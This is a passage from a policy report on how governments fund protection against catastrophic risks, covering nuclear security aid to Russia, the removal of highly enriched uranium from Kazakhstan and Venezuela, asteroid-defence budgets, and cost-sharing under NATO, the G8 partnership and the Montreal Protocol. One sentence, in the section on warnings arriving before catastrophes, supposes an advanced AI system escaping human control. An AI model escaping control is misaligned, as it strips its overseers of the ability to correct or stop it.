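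Sometimes the United States could avoid the problem by removing the weapons. In 1997 it bought 21 nuclear-capable MiG-29 aircraft from Moldova, fearing that Moldova might sell them to a country that wanted a way to deliver nuclear weapons.

Money can do little to secure a country's weapons without its government's consent, as Syria showed. American officials worried about Syria's chemical weapons during the civil war, but securing them by force would probably have required ground troops. Until Syria's government agreed in September 2013 to give up the weapons, the United States mainly helped neighbouring countries watch their borders.

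### Measuring success

By late 2006 the Department of Energy counted 175 buildings in Russia and other countries as secured. They held about 300 tonnes of nuclear material. But the department counted a building as secured once the rapid upgrades were in place, and GAO found that work remained unfinished at 51 of the 175. Energy officials replied that the rapid upgrades reduced some risks, but admitted that the upgrades fell short of the department's goals for most buildings. The department agreed to revise how it counted secured buildings.

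Counting missiles is easier, but even a finished project can fail to serve its purpose. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel from old missiles. In 2002 Russia disclosed that it had used the fuel to launch rockets into space and had none left for the plant, so the money was wasted. CTR also helped build a huge storage site at Mayak for material from dismantled warheads, without an agreement that would let Americans confirm where the material came from.

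Success was hardest to judge in the grants to weapons scientists, which were intended to stop them selling their skills abroad. Some recipients still worked at weapons institutes, but the State Department said the grants were meant to supplement their pay, not to move them to new jobs. In 2000 GAO told Congress that the United States might never know how much the payments reduced the temptation to sell those skills.

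### Who would maintain the alarms?

Unlike the destruction of a missile, security systems for nuclear material need continuing upkeep, because cameras and sensors wear out. Congress wanted Russia to pay the full cost of these systems by 2013, and later extended the deadline to 2018. The two governments agreed on a gradual handover, but the Arms Control Association reported that the plan did not cover warhead storage sites. In 2007 the United States still had no agreed way to check that upgrades at 44 warhead sites were being maintained.

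The best evidence on upkeep comes from 25 Russian sites with nuclear material. American teams rated each site's ability to maintain its security systems on seven points, such as training, repairs and testing. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) compared the ratings GAO had reported in 2010 with the final ratings, most of them from 2012 to 2014. High ratings had become about half again as common and low ratings had fallen by about half, but many sites still scored low on some points. Some of the early equipment was already obsolete.

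Russia ended most of the cooperation in December 2014, and few Americans have visited the sites since. Some of the officials and experts GAO interviewed believed Russia was paying enough to maintain security, while others doubted that it had replaced the American money. The outside experts thought the sites were probably still protected against intruders but probably not against theft by their own staff.

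## Removing highly enriched uranium from other countries

A country that gives up all its highly enriched uranium (HEU) no longer has to maintain guards and alarms to protect it. The United States has led the effort to collect this material, but the uranium came from several suppliers, and in the largest case electricity companies paid most of the cost.

### Bomb material in civilian reactors

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments and medical isotopes rather than electricity. Many use HEU because it packs the most uranium-235 into a given space, so a small core can produce many neutrons. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, the United States exported reactors and fuel to friendly countries, and the Soviet Union did the same for its partners. Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge* counts 20 reactors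 in 17 countries with Russian-origin HEU to return. Britain and China exported smaller amounts. Many of these reactors are at universities and institutes, which have much lighter security than weapons sites.

If a reactor is still running, the first step is to convert it to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 per cent uranium-235. To keep the same amount of uranium-235 in the core, the new fuel must hold over four times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 90 per cent, so engineers had to develop denser fuels. In 2006, specialists still questioned whether the most powerful reactors and the large isotope plants could convert. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026) reports that every major producer of molybdenum-99, an isotope that doctors use in millions of scans a year, has now converted. Around 2000, these producers used 40 to 50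 kg of highly enriched uranium a year.

Next, technicians pack the old fuel and ship it out. In 2026 a team in Venezuela removed 13.5 kg of uranium from a reactor that had shut down in 1991. The team loaded the uranium into a shielded cask, escorted it 100 miles to a port and put it on a British ship to the United States. The uranium was out of the reactor less than six weeks after the team's first site visit, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which runs removals for the US Department of Energy.

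The last step is to store the uranium securely or dilute it. Mixing 1 kg of 90 per cent HEU with about 3.7 kg of natural uranium brings it just below 20 per cent, and mixing it with about 23 kg brings it to the level that power stations use. Reversing this would require an enrichment plant. The uranium doesn't always have to be shipped abroad for dilution. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* includes a plan to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute that country's remaining HEU there.

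### The totals so far

| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium removed or confirmed disposed of since 1996 | over 7,350 kg |
| Reactors and isotope plants converted or confirmed shut | 111 |
| Countries cleared | 34, plus Taiwan |
| Countries that still hold weapons-usable material | 24 |

The reactor figure comes from *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), which Williams gave to Congress as head of NNSA. The latest conversion was in Japan in December 2025. The number of countries is an inference. NNSA counted Nigeria as the 33rd in 2018, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative knows of no country that gave up all its civilian HEU after Nigeria and before Venezuela.

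NNSA considers a country cleared when it has less than 1 kg left, according to its *Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material Minimization* (2018). The number of cleared countries is therefore a poor measure of how much danger has been removed. Nigeria joined the list of cleared countries by giving up just over 1 kg. Britain sent nearly 700 kg to the United States, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *In the News* (2019) called NNSA's largest removal to America. Britain is not on the list because it has nuclear weapons and keeps much more uranium than it sent.

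Most of the easier removals are done. Between April 2018 and May 2026, the total grew by about 850 kg, or roughly 100 kg a year. The department's target for 2027 is 15 kg.

### Project Sapphire

The best-documented removal took place in eastern Kazakhstan before NNSA existed. The Soviet Union had made submarine fuel at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant there and, when it collapsed, left behind about 600 kg of HEU. The uranium was about 90 per cent enriched and enough for at least 20 bombs.

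Kazakhstan made the first move. According to *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022), the plant's director discreetly met an American diplomat in September 1993 in the office of a hunting-equipment company. At a second meeting later that day, he told the diplomat and the American ambassador that the plant held uranium. In December he disclosed its amount and enrichment level. Washington then did nothing for a month, perhaps because officials were busy with Ukraine and North Korea, and perhaps because nobody had ever organised such an operation.

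American officials first considered guarding the uranium in Kazakhstan. They rejected the idea because Kazakhstan could not afford the upkeep, so the United States would have had to keep paying without being sure the site was secure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995) also reports that Iran knew about the plant. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but Russia showed no interest, apart from one junior official who asked for a "cut" of the proceeds.

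President Clinton approved the operation on 7 October 1994, and a team of 31 flew in within days. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Project Sapphire After Action Report* records that the team worked 12-hour shifts, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November. The team repacked about 2,200 kg of metal, pellets, rods and residues from 1,032 assorted containers into 448 standard ones. Bad weather and mechanical faults delayed the aircraft, which left on 20 and 21 November. The whole process took 14 months, including four weeks of packing.

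The Energy and Defense departments paid for their own parts in the operation, and the State Department paid for the uranium. The National Interest's *Celebrating the Success of Project Sapphire* (2014) notes that Nunn–Lugar money covered only some of the cost. Kazakhstan received part of its payment in kind, including medical supplies, computers, patrol vehicles and security equipment. The two governments kept the price secret, and published estimates range from $10 million to $100 million. The table adds the $7 million that Time's *Arms Control* gave as the cost of the operation itself.

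| Source of estimate | Price | Total with operation | Total per kg of HEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline's *Project Sapphire* | $10–20 million | $17–27 million | $28,000–45,000 |
| Laumulin (1995), in *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* | $15–30 million | $22–37 million | $37,000–62,000 |
| Time, from a Pentagon source | about $100 million | about $107 million | about $180,000 |

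Time's figure may include wider aid that the United States promised in the same period. Even so, the deal easily passes the test applied above to Nunn–Lugar. If a stolen bomb would cause the same assumed loss of $1.37 trillion, spending $107 million (about $227 million in 2024 prices) was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of one such attack by at least 1 in 6,000. At the lowest estimate of the deal's cost, a reduction of 1 in 38,000 would have been enough.

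Kazakhstan agreed partly for the money, though an illegal buyer might have paid far more. Its government was also about to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had no use for the uranium and wanted good relations with Washington.

Kazakhstan still had some unirradiated HEU after Sapphire and did not get rid of the last of it until 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA assists in removal of HEU from Kazakhstan* (2020).

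### Uranium that paid its own way

In January 1994, while Sapphire was still in preparation, Russia signed a contract with the United States to dilute 500 tonnes of HEU from dismantled warheads and sell it as fuel for American power stations over 20 years. That is more than 800 times the amount in Sapphire and nearly 70 times everything NNSA has counted since 1996. By about 2009 Russia had diluted 352 tonnes, and the fuel was supplying a tenth of American electricity, according to NNSA. Deliveries ended in 2013.

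The purchase had almost no net cost to American taxpayers, though the National Security Archive (2014) describes it as having none. Congress provided $325 million in the late 1990s to save the deal from a dispute over payment for part of the uranium. Power companies paid the rest, and they would have had to buy fuel from somebody anyway.

The revenue reduced the government's cost almost to zero, so in Olson's terms it hardly mattered that other countries were safer without having paid. The revenue also gave Russia a reason to cooperate. Its atomic energy ministry kept Americans out of most buildings in the weapons complex but was willing to sell them the uranium. Even so, the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, suggested that the United States was exploiting Russia's weakness, and spoke of a "hot war" for world uranium markets.

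This method works only when the fuel is worth more than it costs to recover. The few kilograms of uranium in an old research reactor's spent fuel are rarely worth that much, so a government usually has to pay.

The United States is now trying to make removals useful to industry again. Developers of new reactors want uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which is scarce. NNSA will process the Venezuelan fuel into this material. In May 2026 it finished moving 1.7 tonnes of the material from Japan, Salem (2026) reported in *NNSA completes largest international HALEU shipment*. NNSA's nonproliferation newsletter, *DNN Sentinel* (2026), devoted its summer issue to "energy dominance".

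A new private benefit may help protect the budget, but it could also change which uranium the agency chooses to remove. The Japanese shipment was more than 100 times the size of the Venezuelan shipment, but it was already below the HEU threshold, so moving it did much less to prevent a bomb.

### Why the United States paid

The United States may have acted partly because it felt responsible for its own exports. It offered to take back about 5 tonnes of American-origin highly enriched uranium (HEU) and had received nearly 1,200 kg through a programme with 41 countries, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2017). But a few months later, the National Nuclear Security Administration's total for all HEU and plutonium was nearly 6,500 kg, so most of that material probably came through other routes.

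The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) reports that the United States collected its own spent fuel from the Venezuelan reactor in 1998 and 1999, while the HEU removed in 2026 came from Britain. The United States' responsibility as a supplier may explain why the American fuel went first and the British fuel stayed for another 27 years, but it can't explain why the United States eventually took the British fuel.

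The sums were also small. Congress provided $37.7 million for removals in the 2026 budget year, about 11 cents per American. Reactor conversion and uranium supply cost another $143 million, much of it for work inside the United States. Removal is also easier to defend in a budget than the grants to Russian weapons scientists, whose effect nobody could measure, because officials can weigh the uranium and photograph the aircraft.

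Removals can be expensive even when the total budget is small. For 2027 the department requested $68.9 million and set a target of 15 kg, which comes to $4.6 million per kilogram, compared with at most $180,000 in Sapphire. This comparison overstates the increase, because the request also covers the Norwegian project, training exercises and equipment for emergency removals. Still, a country paying alone has less reason to continue as the cost per kilogram rises, especially if the remaining material is as unsuited to weapons as the Venezuelan uranium, which was enriched to just over 20 per cent and contained less than 3 kg of uranium-235, far too little for a bomb.

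### Splitting the bill

Since 1996, the United States has charged high-income countries a fee to take back American-origin fuel, while covering the costs of poorer ones. It also offers replacement fuel and other incentives only to countries below the high-income level, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*. This saves money while keeping the offer attractive to countries that can't pay.

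The United States helped organise and pay for shipments of Soviet-supplied fuel back to Russia. By 2015 Russia had received over 2,200 kg this way, Exchange Monitor reported. *Current Status of the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return Program* lists 12 countries that no longer have any Russian-origin HEU, including Libya, Serbia and Ukraine. Russia's part was essential because it spared the United States from accepting all the fuel itself. But Bellona warned that Russia lacked safe storage for some of it. If so, a shipment could move the risk to Russia without ending it. China likewise took back the HEU it had supplied to Nigeria.

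### What money could not buy

A country that sees its uranium as a source of status or bargaining power may want something other than money. South Africa has kept roughly 200 kg of HEU from its former weapons programme despite repeated American requests. Belarus agreed in 2010 to give up its HEU, then suspended the deal the next year after the United States imposed sanctions. Ukraine gave up its last HEU in 2012, and in return the United States helped build a new research facility in Kharkiv. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that sites with weapons-usable material could otherwise have been caught up in the war with Russia.

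Russia has helped to remove HEU from other countries but continues to use it in its own civilian reactors. In 2019 it ran over 40 per cent of the world's HEU-fuelled civilian reactors and had no official policy of reducing their number, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019). The United States also has six powerful research reactors that run on HEU. The Energy Department proposed to stop funding their conversion in 2026, but Congress provided more than the department had requested. A country that keeps such reactors is in a weaker position to tell others that they don't need them.

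Iran is the hardest case. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. That stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little under half as much as Sapphire removed. The United States attacked Iran again in 2026, and Kazakhstan has since offered to store the stockpile at Ulba, the plant that Sapphire emptied, as part of a possible peace deal between Iran and the United States. Iran had not accepted when RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* described the offer. NNSA's published total barely changed between April and May 2026, so the agency did not count Iran's uranium as removed in those weeks.

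## Whether sudden events unlock the money

In most of these cases, the protection was worth paying for long before anyone paid. In 1959, six years before Johnson's pledge, the United States already stood to save money by ending smallpox, and Americans had as much to lose from ozone depletion in 1982 as in 1987. The benefit to a state can explain why it pays, but not when it starts. A common explanation for the timing is that governments pay after a sudden event frightens them.

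### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a study of how issues reach the US Congress. It means a sudden, vivid event that draws public and official attention to a danger. Kingdon argued that three things develop largely independently: the problems competing for officials' attention, the solutions specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A policy window opens when someone can attach a ready solution to a pressing problem while the politics are favourable. A focusing event can open a window, and so can a gradual change in statistics such as the crime rate.

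Birkland's *After Disaster* narrowed the idea so it could be tested on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal possible future harm, concentrated on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

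Attention doesn't always lead to action. The Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings attract great attention and seldom change policy. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that policy windows usually open after several events, not one. Resistance to change can come from a policy monopoly, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as a stable arrangement that controls how people define an issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it.

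An event probably caused a programme if officials made the decision soon afterwards, they gave the event as a reason at the time, and nothing else explains the decision equally well. Birkland looked for effects within two years, and that limit is reasonable here too.

| Event | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|
| Coup in Moscow, August 1991 | nothing | up to $400 million (1992) |
| Comet hits Jupiter, July 1994 | no figure | $3.3 million (2008, earliest figure) |
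| Attacks of September 2001 | about $445 million for CTR (2001) | $403 million for CTR (2002) |
| Chelyabinsk meteor, February 2013 | $20.5 million (2013) | $40.5 million (2014) |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4, early 2025 | $296.7 million (2024) | $304.2 million requested (2026) |

These figures leave out the ozone hole because the Montreal Protocol regulated industry and had no comparable budget. Taken alone, they are misleading because they make Chelyabinsk look like a clear success and September 2001 look like a failure.

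### A comet, a meteor and a near miss

Fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994. The next month NASA announced a committee to plan a ten-year search for objects more than about 1 km across. Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, was its chairman. Landis and colleagues, all NASA officials, say the impact gave "significant impetus" to the programme that followed.

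But Congress had started the process three years earlier. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) reproduces the House science committee's 1991 instruction to NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. At a hearing in March 1993 Brown, the committee's chairman, was still trying to persuade sceptical colleagues, and admitted that no asteroid had killed any of their "friends, relatives, or constituents". The comet made Brown's argument easier, but NASA had already designed a search and estimated its cost.

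The comet also brought more attention than money. Congress set the 1 km target almost four years after the impact, and NASA never built the six telescopes in its plan. In 2008 NASA spent at most a third of what the plan had allowed for running costs alone.

Much the same happened with the 140-metre goal. The House Committee on Science's 2005 report on the bill, *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act*, cites press accounts of asteroids passing close to Earth. The bill authorised $20 million a year for two years, but the search received less than $4 million a year for five years after the law passed (Dreier, 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*).

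Dreier, policy chief at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, links the later growth to plans for human spaceflight.

| Budget year | Requested ($ million) | Provided ($ million) | Related plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | move a small asteroid into lunar orbit |
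| 2019 | 150 | 157 | DART |

In its 2011 budget request, the Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and named asteroids among the possible new destinations. It also requested five times as much money for the asteroid search, partly to find asteroids that people could visit. In its 2014 request, the administration doubled the amount because NASA had to find a suitable asteroid before it could move one to lunar orbit.

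The Chelyabinsk meteor exploded in February 2013, and the budget doubled the following year. Dreier points out, however, that the White House had settled the 2014 request before the explosion. The meteor might still have made Congress more willing to grant the request, but Congress had also provided the full amount in 2012 and 2013, so the meteor isn't needed to explain its decision in 2014.

Dreier's explanation is plausible but not certain. An agency asking for money has good reason to connect its request with whatever the president favours, so the wording of the request may not reveal the real motive. The National Research Council had also published its case for more spending in early 2010. Still, the basic argument for the search had not changed since 2005, when it led to a law but almost no money.

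NASA later dropped the plan to move an asteroid, yet the budget kept growing. Dreier attributes Congress's early interest in DART to the Maryland laboratory that managed it, which had no other planetary mission lined up. Officials cited a 2014 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General to justify creating the planetary defence office in 2016. The audit appeared 19 months after the Chelyabinsk meteor, so the meteor may have had some indirect influence.

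The asteroid 2024 YR4 was the first to trigger NASA's formal warning procedure, and its chance of hitting Earth peaked in February 2025. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025), published that May, proposed only 2.5 per cent more for planetary defence than in 2024. Most of the money was for NEO Surveyor, which NASA had committed to years before. The rest, including ground-based searches like the one that found 2024 YR4, would fall from $41 million to $38 million. The Space Review covered a hearing the same month at which Representative George Whitesides said it was reasonable to ask whether NASA should spend more. Fox told the hearing that NASA had looked for a way to send a new mission to Apophis before its 2029 flyby but lacked the money.

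The planetary defence mission kept its funding in a request that cut NASA's science budget by nearly half, but being close to launch explains this better than the asteroid scare does. The same request raised spending on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan with no protective purpose, from $360 million to $494 million. *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026) lists both missions among those nearing launch that the administration again chose to fund.

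Congress eventually gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, 13 per cent more than the request. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, credits a campaign against the science cuts in general. The Planetary Society took part in that campaign, so it has an interest in crediting it, but the claim is consistent with the figures, since Congress gave NASA science as a whole 86 per cent more than the request. AGU (2026) reported that congressional appropriators proposed $283.7 million for the telescope for 2027, less than in 2026.

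### A coup and a terrorist attack

The Moscow coup is the best example of an event that led to funding, since the Nunn–Lugar vote followed within three months. Lugar argued for the measure in the debate by warning of the "seizure, theft, sale or use" of nuclear weapons. Nunn said the world would soon see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or their greatest spread.

Nikitin and Woolf trace the amendment to both the coup and the Soviet collapse that followed. In the passages they quote, the senators emphasised the collapse, so a slower one without a coup might have led to a similar vote later. The senators also had a convenient way to act, which was to attach their proposal to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and they did so.

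The coup created a willingness to pay within weeks, but no programme was ready to use the money, which helps explain the slow start.

Such programmes were already running before the attacks of September 2001, and experts had already raised the fear of nuclear terrorism in Congress in 1996, a year after a cult released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. In January 2001 a task force for the Department of Energy called the possible theft of Russian weapons and materials the "most urgent unmet national security threat". After the September attacks, almost every analyst in the field argued for the programmes as protection against terrorism, and by 2003 the Bush administration described CTR as part of its war on terrorism.

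Funding after the attacks varied by program. CTR's budget fell in 2002 because of a cut the administration had planned beforehand, and it rose only slightly in 2003. The Energy Department's nuclear security work gained more because Congress added emergency funds. From the 2004 budget onwards, the administration also increased spending on border controls and on recovering radioactive sources that terrorists could use in a "dirty bomb".

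Even so, the House blocked Lugar's 2002 proposal to let the Pentagon spend up to $50 million of CTR money outside the former Soviet Union, though the Senate and the administration supported it. A year later the House accepted the idea for short-term projects only, and in 2004 the administration first used the new authority, to help Albania destroy chemical weapons. The September 2001 attacks therefore probably did bring more money and wider powers, but slowly, and for work that its supporters had long advocated.

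### A hole in the sky, and no shock at all

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The hole was vivid, but by Birkland's definition it was closer to a worsening statistic than to a sudden event, because it had developed over several years and scientists found it in their measurements.

The United States began acting with the spray ban of 1978, before the ozone hole was reported, so the hole can't explain why American action started. It may explain why the American position had become so much stronger by November 1986, 18 months after the report.

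The calculations that helped persuade the president's economists in 1987 offer a good rival explanation here too. They concerned skin cancer from gradual ozone loss across the world, not the hole. Scientists firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole only after the treaty was signed. Sunstein acknowledges that vivid examples can distort judgements of risk but leaves this out of his explanation of American policy. This matters because the hole could have made officials take the projections more seriously without appearing in any of them. The hole probably sped up the treaty, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary.

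No comparable shock preceded Johnson's 1965 pledge on smallpox. The disease had been killing people for centuries, and the United States was free of it. DeLeo and colleagues quote Birkland's observation that public health problems usually "become known slowly" as evidence builds up. The opportunity for Johnson's pledge arose for other reasons, mainly diplomacy and the faltering malaria campaign. A large state can therefore start paying without a focusing event.

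### Plans waiting for an opportunity

*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create policies by themselves. Most of these cases fit. The comet helped a search NASA had already designed, the ozone hole strengthened a position the United States already held, and September 2001 gave more force to an old argument. The coup is the main exception, since it turned an unfunded problem into a funded one.

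The difference may be that the coup increased the danger itself, because a government that had guarded thousands of warheads was losing control, while the comet, the meteor and 2024 YR4 left the risk from asteroids unchanged. Those three could only correct people's beliefs about the risk, and officials who already understood it had little reason to change their plans.

A plan can also go unfunded for a long time, then get money because of an event that may have nothing to do with the danger. If Dreier is right, the asteroid search grew because astronauts needed a destination. Such support is useful but unreliable, because it can disappear when the project that prompted it ends.

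### When the first event is the catastrophe

A government that waits for a vivid event before it spends is betting that a small event, which serves as a warning, will come before a catastrophe. If warnings occur at an average rate of *q* a year and catastrophes at a rate of *p*, and the two are independent, the chance that a warning comes first is *q*/(*q* + *p*). Suppose an object like the one that exploded over Chelyabinsk arrives once a century on average, and one of at least 140 metres once in 20,000 years. The chance that the smaller object comes first is then 99.5 per cent. For a danger that produces warnings no more often than catastrophes, the chance of a warning first is at most 50 per cent. An engineered pathogen or an advanced AI system that escaped human control might be such a danger, though nobody knows the rates.

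If only a fraction *a* of warnings leads to action, the chance that governments act in time falls to *aq*/(*aq* + *p*). If *p* and *q* are equal and one warning in four leads to action, the chance is 20 per cent. Even this assumes that protection begins at once, which it did not after the Nunn–Lugar vote.

A catastrophe also does not guarantee protection against the next one. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it unfolded over months in every country. It dominated the agenda in Congress and the press, but by early 2021 it had led to little learning about similar dangers. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a focusing event, but one accompanied by widespread misinformation and political polarisation.

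For a danger of this kind, supporters of protection need a reason to pay that doesn't depend on a disaster, such as an estimate of money saved or a link to a project the government already wants. They can also prepare the legal authority, contracts and foreign agreements in advance. This costs far less than the full programme and would have saved the Pentagon much of the time it lost in 1992.

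## How one payer brings in others

Once one state has shown it will pay to protect everyone, other governments have less reason to contribute. If the United States is going to search for asteroids anyway, a European minister who funds another telescope adds very little safety. Yet other countries have helped pay for several of these programmes, and some ways of bringing them in have worked better than others.

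### Big and Little Atlantis

Olson returned to this problem a year after *The Logic of Collective Action*, in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), written with the economist Richard Zeckhauser. They asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defence than its European NATO allies, who were much closer to the Soviet army. They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which both benefit from any defence that either buys. In the invented figures below, Big Atlantis values each unit of defence twice as highly as Little Atlantis does.

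| Unit | Value to Big | Value to Little | Value to both | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 20 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy three units of defence and Little Atlantis would buy two. When they are allies, Big Atlantis still buys three, but Little Atlantis buys none. As in Olson's privileged group, the larger member pays for everything, and nobody buys the fourth unit, the last one worth its cost to the alliance. In practice the split is less extreme, because a small ally puts some of the money it saves back into defence.

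Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy was for allies to split the cost of each additional unit in proportion to the benefit each gets from it. If Big Atlantis pays 13.3 for the fourth unit and Little Atlantis pays 6.7, both want to buy it. But Little Atlantis has no reason to share the cost of the first three units, which it already gets free. Sharing the cost of all four would cut its net gain from 67.5 to 48.3.

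To test the theory, the two economists ranked 14 NATO members by the size of their economies and by the share of income they spent on defence. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match, and was statistically significant. But it depends heavily on a few countries. It falls to 0.36, which is not significant for 13 countries, if the United States is left out, and rises to 0.73 if Portugal is left out instead. Portugal was small and poor but spent 7.7 per cent of its income on defence, partly to fight an independence movement in Angola. The theory can accommodate this because fighting in Angola brought Portugal a private benefit.

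NATO's common depots and pipelines provide a better test, because members had negotiated what percentage of the cost each would pay. In 1960 the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined national income. It accounted for 74 per cent of their military budgets but only 37 per cent of the cost of the shared facilities. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but another possible reason for it is that the facilities were in Europe and became the property of the countries where they stood.

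Later research has challenged the simple version. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders* (2008) sets out evidence against it and argues that its central claim, that America's allies were free riders, remained unclear more than twenty years later. Other economists have extended the model to include private benefits such as Portugal's. Size is a poor guide to how much a country spends today. NATO estimated that Poland and Estonia spent a larger share of their income on defence in 2024 than the United States did. Olson and Zeckhauser had allowed for this too, since a country on an enemy's border may value defence more. But a theory that can explain both high and low spending by small countries is hard to test without a separate measure of what each one gains.

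### A pledge of $20 billion

A country can attract other donors by matching what they give. If Big Atlantis adds two dollars for every dollar from Little Atlantis, the fourth unit costs Little Atlantis 6.7 instead of 20. The offer works only if Big Atlantis would really keep its money when Little Atlantis gives nothing.

The best-known pledge of this kind came in June 2002, after the attacks of September 2001, when the leaders of the G8, a group of seven large industrial democracies and Russia, created a Global Partnership to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. Its slogan, "10 plus 10 over 10", meant that the United States would provide $10 billion over ten years and the other members together up to $10 billion more, including $2 billion that Russia promised to spend on its own territory.

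Nikitin and Woolf point out that the United States was already spending about $1 billion a year on these programmes, so the American half was not new money. It was therefore not a true matching offer, because few governments would have believed that the United States would stop paying to guard Russian warheads if other countries gave too little.

The Partnership roughly reached its target. In 2014 Nikitin and Woolf cited a State Department total of $21 billion since 2002, though this may cover slightly more than ten years. The total is not broken down by donor. The Congressional Research Service put American appropriations for work in the former Soviet Union at over $13 billion between 1992 and 2012, of which about $10 billion plausibly came in the second decade. That would leave $11 billion from everybody else, or about $9 billion without Russia's promised share. Some of those donors already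 had small programmes, so the new foreign money was probably somewhat less than $9 billion. This is still a large sum for a danger that the United States had already been paying to reduce for ten years.

Two features of the Partnership help to explain why others paid. Each donor government chose its own projects, so it could concentrate on the dangers that worried it most. Old nuclear submarines in Russia's far north, for example, mattered more to neighbouring Norway than to most members. Recipients also had to give donors access to work sites, exempt the aid from tax and protect donors from legal liability. These terms were important in persuading new donors to join. The Partnership copied them from the ones the United States had negotiated with Russia in the 1990s, so much of the difficult legal work was already done.

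When donors choose what to fund, nobody has to fund an important project that no government likes. The Partnership, which had 27 members by April 2014, had no central body to set priorities.

### Fixed shares: the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's members chose a more formal arrangement. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs developing countries face in complying with the treaty, known as "incremental costs". Richer members contribute according to a formula based on the scale for United Nations dues. The treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, circulated a scale for 2027–29 that limits any one country's share to 22 per cent.

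The Fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, and members agreed to add up to $80 million if large developing countries such as China and India joined the treaty. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the Fund had approved $4.27 billion for more than 10,000 projects, 90 per cent of them complete. Almost all of this was new money in that no earlier programme of this kind existed, although some donors may have taken it from other foreign aid.

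The formula is close to Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy. When members agree to add a dollar to the Fund, the United States pays 22 cents and other donors pay 78. This was an excellent bargain for the United States, which expected to gain trillions of dollars from other countries' cuts in CFCs.

But a formula determines only how members divide the total. They still have to agree on the total every three years, and in November 2026 they agreed on much less than their experts had recommended.

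| Period | Total agreed ($ million) | New contributions ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–23 | 540 | 475 |
| 2024–26 | nearly 1,000 | – |
| 2027–29 | 695 | 360 |

The figures for 2021–23 come from IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks* (2022), those for 2024–26 from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), and the latest from the Ozone Secretariat. At 22 per cent, the American share of the new contributions for 2027–29 would be $79 million, or about 8 cents per American per year.

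The treaty's expert panel, TEAP (2026), estimated that developing countries would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–29. During the talks in Kigali, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the panel had lowered the range to $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed total covers 41 to 57 per cent of the revised estimate.

The donors had a reasonable objection, even though this looks like free riding. At talks in July, Australia and the United States said that the previous agreement had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the $335 million left over supports their claim. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, sees the unspent money as a missed opportunity to do more. The purpose of the Fund has also changed. More than half of the estimated need is for reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier refrigerants. HFCs warm the climate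 but do not damage the ozone layer, so the American estimates of lives saved from skin cancer are no reason to pay for this work.

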